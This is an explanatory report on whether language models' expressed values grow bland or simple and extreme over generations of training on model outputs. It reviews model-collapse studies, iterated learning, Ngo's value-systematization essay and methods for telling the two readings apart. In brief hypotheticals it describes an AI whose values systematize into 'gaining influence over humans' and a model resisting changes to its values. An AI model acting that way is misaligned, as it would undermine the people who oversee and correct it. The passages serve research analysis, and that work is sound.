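# Are AI values becoming bland, or simple and extreme? Measurements that could tell the two apart across model generations

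## What does it mean for AI values to become bland, or to become simple and extreme?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large collections of text. At first, people had written nearly all of that text. Today a growing part comes from earlier language models, so a new model picks up some of its predecessors' habits, including how they answer questions about right and wrong. How those habits change over many generations of models is an open question. One guess is that the values they express become bland, and another is that they become simple and extreme.

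An early model might have many loosely held opinions. It gives definite answers when asked whether a nurse may lie to comfort a dying patient, or whether a city should clear an old cemetery to build flats. But its answers are not very consistent with each other, and a small change of wording can flip them. Several releases later, the model might have two descendants. One answers both questions with some version of "it depends on what matters to you", and when a user insists on a choice, it picks each side about half the time. The other applies a single principle to every question, such as that the right act is whichever leaves the least suffering, and no rewording changes its answers.

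The hedging descendant fits the *blandness reading*, the hypothesis that values drift towards mild, generic, weakly held positions from one generation to the next. The single-minded descendant fits the *systematization reading*, also called crystallization, the hypothesis that a few simple values, applied widely and held strongly, replace the many loose ones. A principle is "extreme" here if it applies widely and little can outweigh it, so even a decent principle can be extreme.

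In this report, a model's values are regularities in what it writes and in which options it picks. If a model recommends honesty over kindness in 90 of 100 conversations where the two conflict, it values honesty over kindness in this sense. This definition leaves open whether the model feels or experiences anything. Researchers often give a model a fixed set of survey questions and treat its scores as the coordinates of a single point, which is the model's *value profile*.

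### How one model's output reaches the next

Training has two main stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to slightly raise the probability of the token that came next. After trillions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, so it has no settled opinions of its own yet. The second stage, *post-training*, turns it into an assistant. Developers have it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), raise the probability of answers that raters prefer (preference optimization), and reward it for doing well on tasks (reinforcement learning).

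The finished model still works with probabilities. Software draws each token of an answer from them, so the same question can get different answers. A loosely held opinion is, roughly, one that the model gives 60 times when the question is asked 100 times.

A *model generation* is one release in a developer's line of models or, in an experiment, one round of training on the last model's outputs. A *lineage* is the series of successive releases in one developer's model family. Text passes between generations in several ways, most visibly through the open web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors by AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 held text that a model had generated or edited, and that this share has risen by 8.1 percentage points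 a year since early 2025. The share is highest on the least connected sites (27.5%) and lowest on the most central ones (11.6%). The share in training text may differ, because developers filter what they collect and many of these pages mix human and machine writing.

The other routes are deliberate. In distillation, a developer trains a new student model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Developers also fine-tune assistants on answers that models wrote, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes this synthetic data as an increasingly important part of post-training. This last route may well matter most for values, since an assistant acquires its usual way of handling moral questions in post-training. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility of a slower route, in which people who read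 a lot of machine text start to write differently, so that even newly collected human text carries some of the models' habits.

### Tail loss and model collapse

The argument that AI values are becoming bland starts from a fact about sampling, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a die. If ten rolls of a fair die produce no 2, a new die weighted to match those rolls can never show a 2, and neither can any die copied from it. At least one face is missing in about 73% of runs of ten rolls.

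Opinions can disappear in the same way. If a model expresses an unusual view in one answer out of 100, and its successor learns from 100 of its answers, there is a 37% chance that none of those answers contains the view. Common views persist for a long time, while the rare outputs in the "tails" of the distribution disappear first. This loss of rare outputs is called *tail loss*.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature* in July 2024, made the effect famous. It uses the name "model collapse" for a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, models lose information about the tails of the original data distribution. Later they converge on something that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with far less variety. Finite samples are the main cause,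 but the model may also be too limited to represent the data, and the learning procedure may introduce errors.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue every passage in the dataset, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. The models got clearly worse at predicting real text when none of the original data was kept, but only slightly worse when a random 10% of it was mixed back in each round. Over the generations, more of the outputs were text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect from tail loss. But some outputs formed a new tail of text that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A rare behaviour in a late model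 may therefore be new rather than inherited from an early one.

It is tempting to conclude that repeated copying pulls everything towards the middle, but the mathematics does not support this. In the die-like case, where the process runs until one outcome is left, the chance that a given outcome is the survivor equals its share at the start. An opinion that the first model voiced 5% of the time has a 5% chance of ending up as the only one. The bell curve gives a similar lesson. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, consider a curve with a spread of one unit, where each generation draws *n* samples from the last and takes their average as its new centre. After *T* generations the expected squared distance from the original centre is

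*T* / *n*

With 100 samples a round, the centre has typically drifted about half a unit after 25 rounds, in a random direction. If each generation re-estimates the spread instead, the spread shrinks towards zero. Together, the two effects produce a narrow distribution in an arbitrary place.

The pull towards the typical has to come from something else, and one source is the way text is usually generated. Many generation methods favour likely sequences instead of sampling faithfully from the model's probabilities, so even a perfect model would over-represent what is common (*ForTIFAI*, 2025). The OPT-125m experiment used such a method. Developers can also push in any direction they like by choosing which outputs to keep.

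### What later work changed

In the most alarming experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the output to the earlier data. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The error on unseen stories rose round after round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

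In their image experiment, accumulating data only slowed the collapse. Later generations of generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. This is a fair analogy for losing an unusual moral opinion, since the model still works but no longer produces something uncommon.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that the replacement set-up is unrealistic because earlier data stays on the internet after a model is trained. For the die-like process, they estimate that the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. Taken at face value, this means that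 with the amount of text that exists, trillions of models could be trained before anyone would notice the onset of total collapse. They do expect tail loss, in which some rare content disappears, but say it is unclear how much will disappear and how fast.

Keeping real data in the training set does not fully solve the problem either. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that training on a mix with too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone. In the small language models of *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a fixed share of synthetic text did lasting harm, but training first on *good* synthetic text and then on real text worked better than training on real text alone. The source of the synthetic data seems to matter a lot. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive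 Learning?* (2026), a model trained only on another model's output can remain stable if that other model is anchored in stable data. The fear that models will end up producing gibberish has therefore faded, and *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) identifies narrowness as the likelier harm, with models reproducing frequent patterns well but increasingly missing the long tail of human diversity.

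These experiments measured prediction error or the appearance of generated images, not values. Moral opinions could plausibly become less varied, much as glasses became rarer in the generated images, but this is an extrapolation.

Passing something down a chain of learners, which cognitive scientists study as "iterated learning", can also create order. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which participants learned made-up words for moving coloured shapes, and each participant's answers became the next one's lesson. Within a few rounds, the random strings had given way to a handful of catch-all words, such as "tuge" for anything that moved horizontally. The experimenters then ran it again, this time removing scenes that shared a word before passing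 the language on. Now the words developed parts with meanings, such as "l-" at the front for blue and "-plo" at the end for bouncing. The same kind of chain produced vague words in one case and a compact system in the other, depending on whether anything penalized vagueness. The experiment concerned words rather than values, but it shows why simplification over generations does not have to produce vagueness.

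### Ngo's account of value systematization

*Value systematization* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives the fullest statement of the idea that values might simplify into a system. Ngo defines value systematization as a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. He thinks utilitarianism systematizes ordinary morality in a similar way, as people start from the usual moral intuitions and come to see most of them as consequences of a single concern for welfare.

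In Ngo's account, a pressure towards simplicity, which favours fewer and broader values, competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, which favours keeping existing ones. On this view, utilitarians give simplicity unusual weight and accept some unwelcome conclusions in return. One of Ngo's examples shows how a simple value can become extreme. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and, no longer restrained by the old value, starts to lie whenever lying is useful.

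Ngo uses the phrase "grokking values" to sum up how this could happen in a neural network. In grokking, a network that has long since stopped improving on its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones with further training. The standard explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions, which generalize. If that bias also applies to a model's values, one rule could replace many separate tendencies and cover them all. Ngo also sees a second route, in which the model reasons about how to trade its goals off against each other and training then builds the conclusions into its weights.

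The essay's examples include both worrying and benign outcomes. A model that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might end up valuing "gaining influence over humans". One that values obedience and human morality might end up valuing doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes a narrow one. For example, a model that values acquiring resources, and then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, may end up valuing money. Ngo acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative, and thinks that AI systems may systematize less than people do because they have more room for complicated values.

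Readers of the essay mainly questioned why a mind would be motivated to simplify its values. One commenter asked why a mind that values X, Y and Z would start to care for its own sake about a simple rule W that generates all three, when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter argued that the drive to simplify would itself have to be a value, and strong enough to outweigh the others. The same commenter doubted that blind training could produce this change, because the human examples come from people deliberately doing moral philosophy. Ngo replied that loose values are less well defined than this argument assumes. Rules such as "do not lie" and "do not kill" don't determine what to do when they conflict, and a capable mind has a reason to fix that.

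Another commenter observed that people mostly follow whichever feeling is stronger at the moment and get by, so a clash between values may not need repairing. A further reply was that a mind can resolve a clash by adding an exception. Chess players' rules become finer and gain more exceptions as the players improve, and if values develop like that, experience makes them more complicated. This seems the most serious objection because it implies the opposite of what Ngo expects, and only observing actual models can settle it.

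According to another comment, a simple rule that somebody writes down is only a description of their values, and the values themselves may be as complicated as before. The same could be true of a model that states one grand principle when asked but still chooses according to its old mixture of values. Its choices therefore have to count as evidence alongside what it says.

### Why less variety fits both readings

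People sometimes describe the blandness reading as "regression to the mean", which has two senses. In the loose sense, values move towards some middle, such as the midpoint of a scale or the average human opinion. *Statistical regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again, because part of the first score was chance. If researchers pick the ten survey questions on which an old model looked most opinionated and put them to a new model, the answers will probably look milder even if the two models are identical. Only the change that remains after subtracting this effect is a real drift towards the middle.

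A deeper problem with measuring variety, which better statistics cannot fix, is that it falls whether a model's values become bland or become simple and extreme. Given 100 moral dilemmas, the early model from the beginning of this section will produce a wide mix of verdicts and reasons. The hedging descendant gives much the same reply to all of them, and so does the one with a single principle. The number of distinct answers would also fall in a model that had merely lost its rarer answers and drifted in a random direction. Averages can mislead in a similar way, because a mean score near the midpoint may come from mild answers throughout, or from a strong yes to half the questions and a strong no to the rest.

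Four families of measurement can do better. The first is the position and spread of value profiles, meaning where a model's survey answers lie and how widely they vary within a model, between models and between values. The second is firmness when values conflict. It covers *decisiveness*, or how far a model's choice probabilities lie from fifty-fifty when it repeatedly compares the same two options, and *coherence*, or how well all its choices fit one consistent ranking. The third is *context consistency*, the share of the variation in value scores that stays the same across languages, tasks, roles and wordings.

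The fourth family is about *rare intense dispositions*, tendencies that are strong but appear in few conversations. A tendency that appears once in 10,000 conversations barely changes an average, so finding it requires either a very large number of conversations or tests designed to provoke it.

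## What would each reading predict?

Some arithmetic makes the two readings easier to compare. Suppose a model has to choose between telling a dying patient a painful truth and telling a kind lie, and picks the truth in 60 of 100 attempts. The odds of the truth are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*, is a convenient measure of how strong a preference is:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

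Here *p* is the probability that the model picks the truth. The log-odds are zero for a fifty-fifty choice, positive if the model leans towards the truth and negative if it leans towards the lie. A 60% preference for the truth has log-odds of about 0.41.

### Shrinkage and sharpening

In a toy model of the blandness reading, each generation multiplies all of its predecessor's log-odds by 0.5. The 60% choice becomes 55%, then 52.5%, then 51.3%. A 90% preference falls to 75%, 63% and 57%. This is *shrinkage*, and any factor between 0 and 1 eventually brings every preference close to 50%. No preference changes sides, and the strongest ones remain the strongest, but that order becomes hard to see. If researchers ask the 51.3% question 100 times, the model picks the option it slightly prefers fewer than 50 times in more than a third of such batches.

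*Sharpening* uses a factor above 1. A factor of 2 squares the odds each generation, so the 60% choice rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three generations. A 90% preference passes 99.9% after two.

A common software setting, the temperature, has the same effect without any change in the model. When a program draws the next token, it can divide the log-odds between tokens by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles them. Researchers who compare generations therefore have to hold the temperature fixed, or they may mistake a new default setting for a change of values.

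The toy models also show that "variety" needs a careful definition, because shrinkage can lower or raise it depending on whether a test lets the model hedge. Free-text answers become less varied, because every reply turns into the same hedge. But if the model has to name one option, its repeated answers to a single question become more varied.

### Confident blandness

If shrinkage and sharpening were the only possibilities, forced choices would tell them apart, because shrinkage pushes choices towards fifty-fifty and sharpening pushes them away from it. But a model could also firmly prefer the moderate option every time, and this test couldn't distinguish that from sharpening. Post-training could plausibly produce such a model if raters seldom object to a compromise.

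Suppose a colleague has taken money from the office. The moderate option is a private talk and the drastic one is to call the police. Let *s* stand for how far the facts favour the private talk, from −2 (the colleague emptied the pension fund) to +2 (the colleague took five pounds for a taxi and meant to return it). A simple formula for the model's preference for the private talk is

log-odds = *b* + *w* × *s*

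where *w* is the weight that the model gives to the stakes and *b* is a fixed lean towards the moderate option, whatever the stakes. The probabilities of recommending the private talk are then as follows.

| Model | *b* | *w* | Pension fund (*s* = −2) | Evenly balanced (*s* = 0) | Taxi fare (*s* = +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| After shrinkage | 0 | 0.5 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
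| After sharpening | 0 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Confident blandness | 3 | 0.1 | 94% | 95% | 96% |

If researchers measured only how far the choices lie from fifty-fifty, the last model would look the firmest of the four, even though it gives almost the same verdict on the pension fund as on the taxi fare. This is *confident blandness*, in which variety falls and choices look firm but the answers barely respond to the stakes. To detect it, researchers have to vary the stakes and measure how steeply the choice probabilities change.

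They also have to vary different kinds of stakes separately. If a model's values concern only suffering, its choices should change sharply with the number of people who suffer and hardly at all with the number of promises broken. The confidently bland model's choices should barely change with either. Changing the list of options also helps. Adding an even milder option, such as saying nothing, puts the private talk in the middle of a longer list. Replacing the police with something gentler than a private talk makes the private talk the drastic option. A model that picks whatever looks moderate will then abandon the private talk, while a model with a real principle about theft has no reason to switch.

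### What copying alone would do

Shrinkage and sharpening both involve a steady push in one direction. Copying from a finite sample involves no such push, but it produces its own pattern, which can resemble either one.

Suppose a model's answers on some value scale form a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the centre. The next generation sees *n* of these answers and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those *n* answers most probable. The new centre is the sample's average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from *that* average. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance tends to come out too small. The expected shortfall is σ²/*n*:

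expected new variance = σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)

After *T* generations, the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/*n*)^*T*. With 100 answers per generation, 78% of the original variance remains after 25 generations and 37% after 100.

Meanwhile the centre wanders. Each new average misses the previous centre by an expected squared distance of one *n*th of the current variance, and it is as likely to miss on one side as on the other. The steps get shorter as the curve narrows. Adding them up gives

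expected squared drift = σ² × [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*T*]

The two formulas add up to σ², so the centre's displacement grows by exactly as much as the spread of the answers shrinks. In the long run the curve narrows to a spike, typically one original standard deviation (σ) from the original centre. Collapsed models would therefore be scattered about as widely as the first model's individual answers, rather than necessarily returning to the original mean.

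Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, simulated 25 chains that started from the same bell curve, with each generation fitted to 100 samples from the one before. The spread went to zero in every chain, while the centres settled in different places. Their fitting rule divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which corrects the underestimate of variance and keeps the expected variance constant. The chains still collapse because errors in the variance multiply from one generation to the next. If the variance is equally likely to fall by half or rise by half, the average change is zero, but one fall and one rise leave only 75% of it (0.5 × 1.5). A few chains with an enormous spread keep the average up, so researchers who average the spread over many chains could miss a collapse that is happening in nearly all of them.

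The process is slow if the samples are large. According to Suresh and colleagues, the spread takes roughly as many generations to disappear as there are samples in each generation. They also prove that, when a model either voices an opinion or doesn't, an opinion that appears 100 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations of pure copying. No developer has released anywhere near 100 generations of a model, so copying errors alone would remove only very rare opinions.

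Yes-or-no answers are the most misleading case. When Suresh and colleagues started chains at 20% "yes", every one ended at either 0% or 100%. As with the die, the chance of ending at 100% equals the starting share of "yes". *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares this to genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene takes over a finite population without having any advantage. A model that chooses truth over kindness 60% of the time could drift in the same way into always choosing the same one, without any pressure towards firmness.

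A large set of questions can distinguish shrinkage, sharpening and drift. If the first model chose one option 60% of the time on each of 1,000 questions, shrinkage would bring average support for those options down to 50%, and sharpening would raise it to nearly 100%. Drift would leave the average near 60%, because the final model would always choose the originally favoured option on about 600 questions and never choose it on the other 400. A developer has only one lineage to study, but many questions can substitute for many lineages if their answers drift independently. Answers that depend on the same underlying attitude would flip together, which would weaken the test.

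Xu and colleagues describe training on a predecessor's outputs as a random walk, in which the sample size sets the length of the steps and the fitting procedure can give them a direction. Selecting which outputs to train on can also give them a direction. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) first consider the case where each generation adds its data to all earlier data. With 100 samples per generation, their formula implies that about 98% of the original variance survives indefinitely and that the centre typically moves only an eighth of a standard deviation. But if each generation keeps only the outputs closest to some target, the centre moves to the target and the variance disappears, even though no old data is discarded. The variance falls quickly at first, then more slowly.

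The target depends on what raters reward, so it can be mild if they reward tactful hedging or strict if they reward firm refusals. Position and spread can also change separately. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025), for instance, found that a political lean kept growing over generations of GPT-2 even when countermeasures limited the collapse.

### Iterated learning and the learner's prior

Iterated learning theory offers another answer to where a chain of learners ends up. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when each learner follows Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data. It multiplies each probability by how well that hypothesis explains the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. They suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of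 evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. The prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to learn than another, including earlier experience and general tendencies of the learning procedure.

Their worked example has two languages, but the same arithmetic applies to two dispositions, hedging and applying a single principle. Suppose both produce the same reply to half of all questions. On the other half they differ, and 5% of replies are slips that fit the wrong disposition. Each learner sees one question with one reply, settles on a disposition, and then answers one new question for the next learner. The prior probability of hedging is 60%.

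Now suppose each learner picks a disposition at random in proportion to its probability, which Griffiths and Kalish call sampling. The chance that a late learner hedges then approaches 60%, whatever the first learner did, because every learner applies the prior again but the first learner's data enters the chain only once. With these numbers, the influence of the starting point falls by about 60% with each generation.

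The result changes if each learner simply adopts the more probable disposition. A question on which the two dispositions agree provides no evidence, so the learner falls back on its prior and hedges. A chain that currently applies the principle therefore switches to hedging in 52.5% of generations: 50% because the question was uninformative and 2.5% because of a slip. A hedging chain switches back only after a slip on an informative question, which happens in 2.5% of generations. In the long run the share of hedgers is

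52.5 / (52.5 + 2.5) ≈ 95%

A prior of 51% would lead to the same 95%, because the calculation doesn't use the 60% figure. If the 51% prior favored the principle instead, 95% of late learners would be principled. So the same theory can predict either blandness or systematization, depending on which disposition has a slightly higher prior.

Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be seen as a version of picking the most probable hypothesis. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this idea to language models. They prove that in a long enough chain of such learners with the same prior, all the probability ends up on one hypothesis, at a peak of the prior. If somebody filters the data between generations, it ends up on a peak among the hypotheses that pass the filter. A good alternative disappears even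 if its prior was only slightly lower.

Ren and colleagues tested this with four language models, at first without changing any weights. A model saw examples of which objects switched on a light, wrote a rule, and produced new examples for a fresh copy of itself. The researchers named one object "screen" and added to the instructions a sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. This irrelevant hint made rules in which the screen was "off" more likely from the start, and the bias generally grew over the generations, particularly where the examples gave little information about the screen. Checking each rule against the original examples made the rules more accurate but did not remove the bias, because biased and unbiased rules could both pass.

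In another of their tests, a model started with a list of 20 acronyms, ten of them common words, and repeatedly extended it. Without a filter, common words rose to 96% of the output. When only uncommon acronyms could pass to the next round, the share stayed at 50%. A filter can evidently counteract a prior, but only for properties it checks. If mild and single-minded answers seem equally helpful, a developer who selects for helpfulness may have no influence on which way the model develops.

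Researchers don't yet know what a language model's prior over values looks like. Human text contains many moral outlooks, and a model that averages over them might learn mild answers most easily. Gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions could instead favour a single rule. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a fresh model on a few moral judgements that fit both a compromise and a principle, then asking it about cases where the compromise and the principle imply different judgements.

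All this assumes that every learner has the same prior, but developers change the data and training methods between releases. Simulations in *When extremists win* suggest that when learners differ, those with the most extreme biases distort the whole chain. A learner with weak biases mostly passes on what it was taught, while one with very strong biases teaches the same thing whatever it was taught, so the chain keeps returning to the strong biases. If models from several developers learn from each other's text, the resulting values may not be close to the average of the models' values.

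### Counting a model's values

The systematization reading predicts that a model's preferences will sharpen and that a few values will come to guide choices that many values guided before. Sharper preferences alone don't show this, because a model could become more decided about honesty, loyalty, fairness and freedom all at once, and it would then have many strong values in place of many loose ones. Testing this reading therefore also requires a way to count a model's values.

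Suppose researchers present a model with several hundred situations and score how strongly its response in each one supports each of four values. If the model has one underlying concern, the four scores will rise and fall together. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the independent directions in which the scores vary. The amount of variation along each direction is its *eigenvalue*. The *effective number of dimensions* is

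(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Four equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 4, and a single non-zero one gives 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 10² / 30, or about 3.3. Eigenvalues of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same sum but give 100 / 81.4, or about 1.2. A model with this second set has nearly all its variation along one direction.

Uniform shrinkage and uniform sharpening both leave this number unchanged. For example, halving every preference divides each eigenvalue by four, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the result is still 3.3. Getting from the first model to the second requires multiplying the preferences along the main direction by 1.5 and those along the other three by about 0.4. In the toy models, then, systematization is sharpening in one direction combined with shrinkage in the rest.

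Random noise in the scores, however, may make shrinkage look like a small rise in the number of dimensions. If noise adds 1 to every eigenvalue, the original model measures 3.6 dimensions and the shrunken one 3.9, because the noise is equal in all directions and makes up more of the shrunken model's total.

The number of dimensions can fall for more than one reason. A confidently bland model could make nearly all its choices by how moderate each option looks, which would bring the number close to 1. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures how systematically the forms of sentences match their meanings. That score can rise merely because forms and meanings have both become less varied, so the paper checks it against effective rank, a related way of counting dimensions. A low number of dimensions is similarly hard to interpret unless the model also responds strongly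 to the relevant stakes.

In *Value systematization*, Ngo observes that people have a strong urge to systematize their morals but rarely their taste in food. If the same is true of models, systematization should lower the number of dimensions for moral questions and leave it about the same for matters of taste, whereas a general loss of variety should lower it for both. Ngo adds that once a model has merged most of its values into one, further training may discard a leftover value that does not fit, because it is disproportionately complicated to keep.

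### Can a simple value be mild?

Simplicity and extremity need not go together. Ngo considers the fear that systematization will end in an AI that maximizes some absurdly simple physical pattern, and gives reasons to doubt it. One is that a model that also wants to preserve its existing values would resist such a radical change. Another is that simplicity depends on the concepts a mind already has, so for a model that understands people, "maximizing human flourishing" may be almost as simple as "maximizing power". Ngo also gives more ordinary examples of systematization, such as a person who extends their concern for family and friends to a far wider circle.

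A systematized value can make someone more permissive. One comment under Ngo's essay quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people in 12 groups about disgusting but harmless acts, including one involving a dead chicken. Students at the University of Pennsylvania, who were unusually devoted to the principle that only harm makes an act wrong, were the only group in which a majority (73%) tolerated the act with the chicken. On a survey scale from "never acceptable" to "always acceptable", they would look permissive about such acts but might look strict about cruelty.

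This objection succeeds against any test that treats harsh survey answers as a sign of systematization. It is weaker against the definition of "extreme" as applying widely and being hard to outweigh, because researchers can measure simplicity by the effective number of dimensions and, separately, extremity by the response to competing stakes. A model with one dominant concern for suffering may still refuse to break a serious promise for a trivial gain in comfort, in which case its values are simple but not extreme. Its values are both simple and extreme if it breaks the promise for any gain, however small.

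Mildness may itself be a systematized value, which would make the two readings harder to tell apart. A model might learn a rule such as "never take sides on questions that divide people" and apply it everywhere. Its answers would all be bland, but they would follow from one simple, strongly held value. Changing the stakes would not reveal this, since the rule could make the model just as unresponsive as a habit of choosing the middle option.

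Two other changes to the test might distinguish weak preferences from a principle of neutrality. Researchers can make neutrality harmful, for example by describing a mediator whose silence will let one party cheat the other. A model with weak preferences has little reason to stay neutral consistently in such cases, while one that values neutrality should. Researchers can also replace lists of options with tasks that have no visible middle, such as editing a one-sided pamphlet or setting the rules for an online forum. A principle of neutrality should carry over to these tasks, but a habit of picking the middle item on a list probably would not. If neutrality does carry over, the blandness reading is right about the content of the model's values and the systematization reading is right about their structure, so it would be misleading to count the model as evidence for only one of them.

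### The predictions side by side

Guo and colleagues label each prediction by whether a result would support their theory specifically or would also fit rival accounts of model collapse. The table below does the same for the measurements in this report. "Sharpening" here means concentrating on a few values, as the systematization reading requires. Researchers usually measure coherence by fitting a utility model, which assigns each outcome a single number, and testing how well those numbers predict the AI's choices.

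Decisiveness and the response to stakes together distinguish all three cases, though no single row does. Shrinkage lowers both, and sharpening raises both for the stakes its values cover. Confident blandness combines high decisiveness with almost no response to stakes.

| Measurement | Shrinkage | Sharpening | Confident blandness | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of free-text answers | Falls | Falls | Falls | No |
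| Distance of survey answers from the midpoint | Falls | Rises where the values apply, may fall elsewhere | Falls | Partly: a general rise favours sharpening, but a fall is ambiguous |
| Decisiveness in forced choices | Falls towards fifty-fifty | Rises | Rises | Yes, between shrinkage and the other two |
| Response to changing stakes | Weakens for all stakes | Strengthens for stakes the values cover, weakens for others | Close to zero for all stakes | Yes, between sharpening and the other two |
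| Coherence | Looks lower, because near-even choices come out in random order | Rises | High, until the list of options changes | Partly: a fall favours shrinkage |
| Effective number of dimensions | Unchanged, or slightly higher because of noise | Falls | Often falls | Partly: a fall counts against uniform shrinkage |
| Context consistency | Falls, as effects of wording outweigh weak preferences | Rises | High where a middle option is visible, lower elsewhere | Partly: needs tasks without a visible middle option |
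| Rare intense dispositions | Fade | Some grow, others disappear | Fade | Partly: growth counts against shrinkage and confident blandness, but copying errors can also create new ones |

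## How much apparent change between generations is measurement error?

In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of parents and their adult children. The children of very tall parents were taller than average but usually shorter than their parents, and the children of very short parents were less short. On average, a child's height was only about two-thirds as far from the typical height as the parents' heights. The spread of heights still stays about the same across generations, with different families at the extremes, because very tall children also usually have parents who are shorter than they are.

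Scores from two successive models can show the same pattern when nothing has changed, because each score is partly luck. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of psychological tests, treats an observed score as a *true score* (the average over endless repetitions) plus an error. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, explains why extreme scores mislead. The error is part of the observed score, so unusually high scores tend to contain positive errors. A retest brings a fresh error that averages zero, which gives

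expected retest score = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

Suppose a model's honesty score is 2 standard deviations above the average of all its value scores, and the reliability of the scores is 0.6. Even if the next model is an exact copy, its expected honesty score is only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above the average. A researcher who didn't know this would report that the gap between honesty and the average value had shrunk by 40%.

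The mean in the formula is the average of the scores the researcher picked from, not the midpoint of the scale. If a model averages 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives one value a 3, the expected retest score is about 3.5. That is further from the midpoint, so regression to the mean doesn't always look like blandness.

### Picking the striking values

If researchers follow only a model's most striking values, measurement error will make those values appear to fade on average, even in an identical successor. If a model's scores on 100 values form a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a reliability of 0.6, the same ten will average about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean (0.6 × 1.75) in the successor.

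The same scores can support the opposite conclusion. If the researchers pick the *new* model's ten highest values and look them up in the old model, those values will look milder there, as if they had since grown stronger. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments*, a paper on tests that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, warns that the artefact works in both directions. It found that re-measuring only the top-ranked genes gave less accurate results, and it recommends sampling the whole range. For values, this means comparing the spread of all 100 scores. Horace Secrist, a statistics professor, missed this in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), where he argued from a large amount of data that firms' profit rates were converging on the average, although their variability had hardly changed.

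Selection can also make a new model's opinions seem firmer than the old model's when they aren't. *Regressive research*, an article about studies of unconscious thought, describes a hypothetical study that sorts people into "aware" and "unaware" groups using a test no better than a coin toss. The "unaware" group would still do well on the main task, which would look like evidence of unconscious perception. Similarly, if researchers select questions on which an old model split its answers evenly, some of those splits will be due to chance. The next model will seem to have formed opinions on these questions, as the systematization reading predicts.

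One remedy is to select the values using half of the old model's runs and take their starting scores from the other half, because chance errors in the second half did not affect the selection. Another is to correct the scores by formula. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods for health studies, describes several proposed corrections that shrink the first score towards the mean according to its correlation with the follow-up score. This would be risky for model generations, because real change also lowers the correlation between an old model and a new one, so the correction would treat some real change as measurement error. Testing the old model twice is a safer way to estimate reliability.

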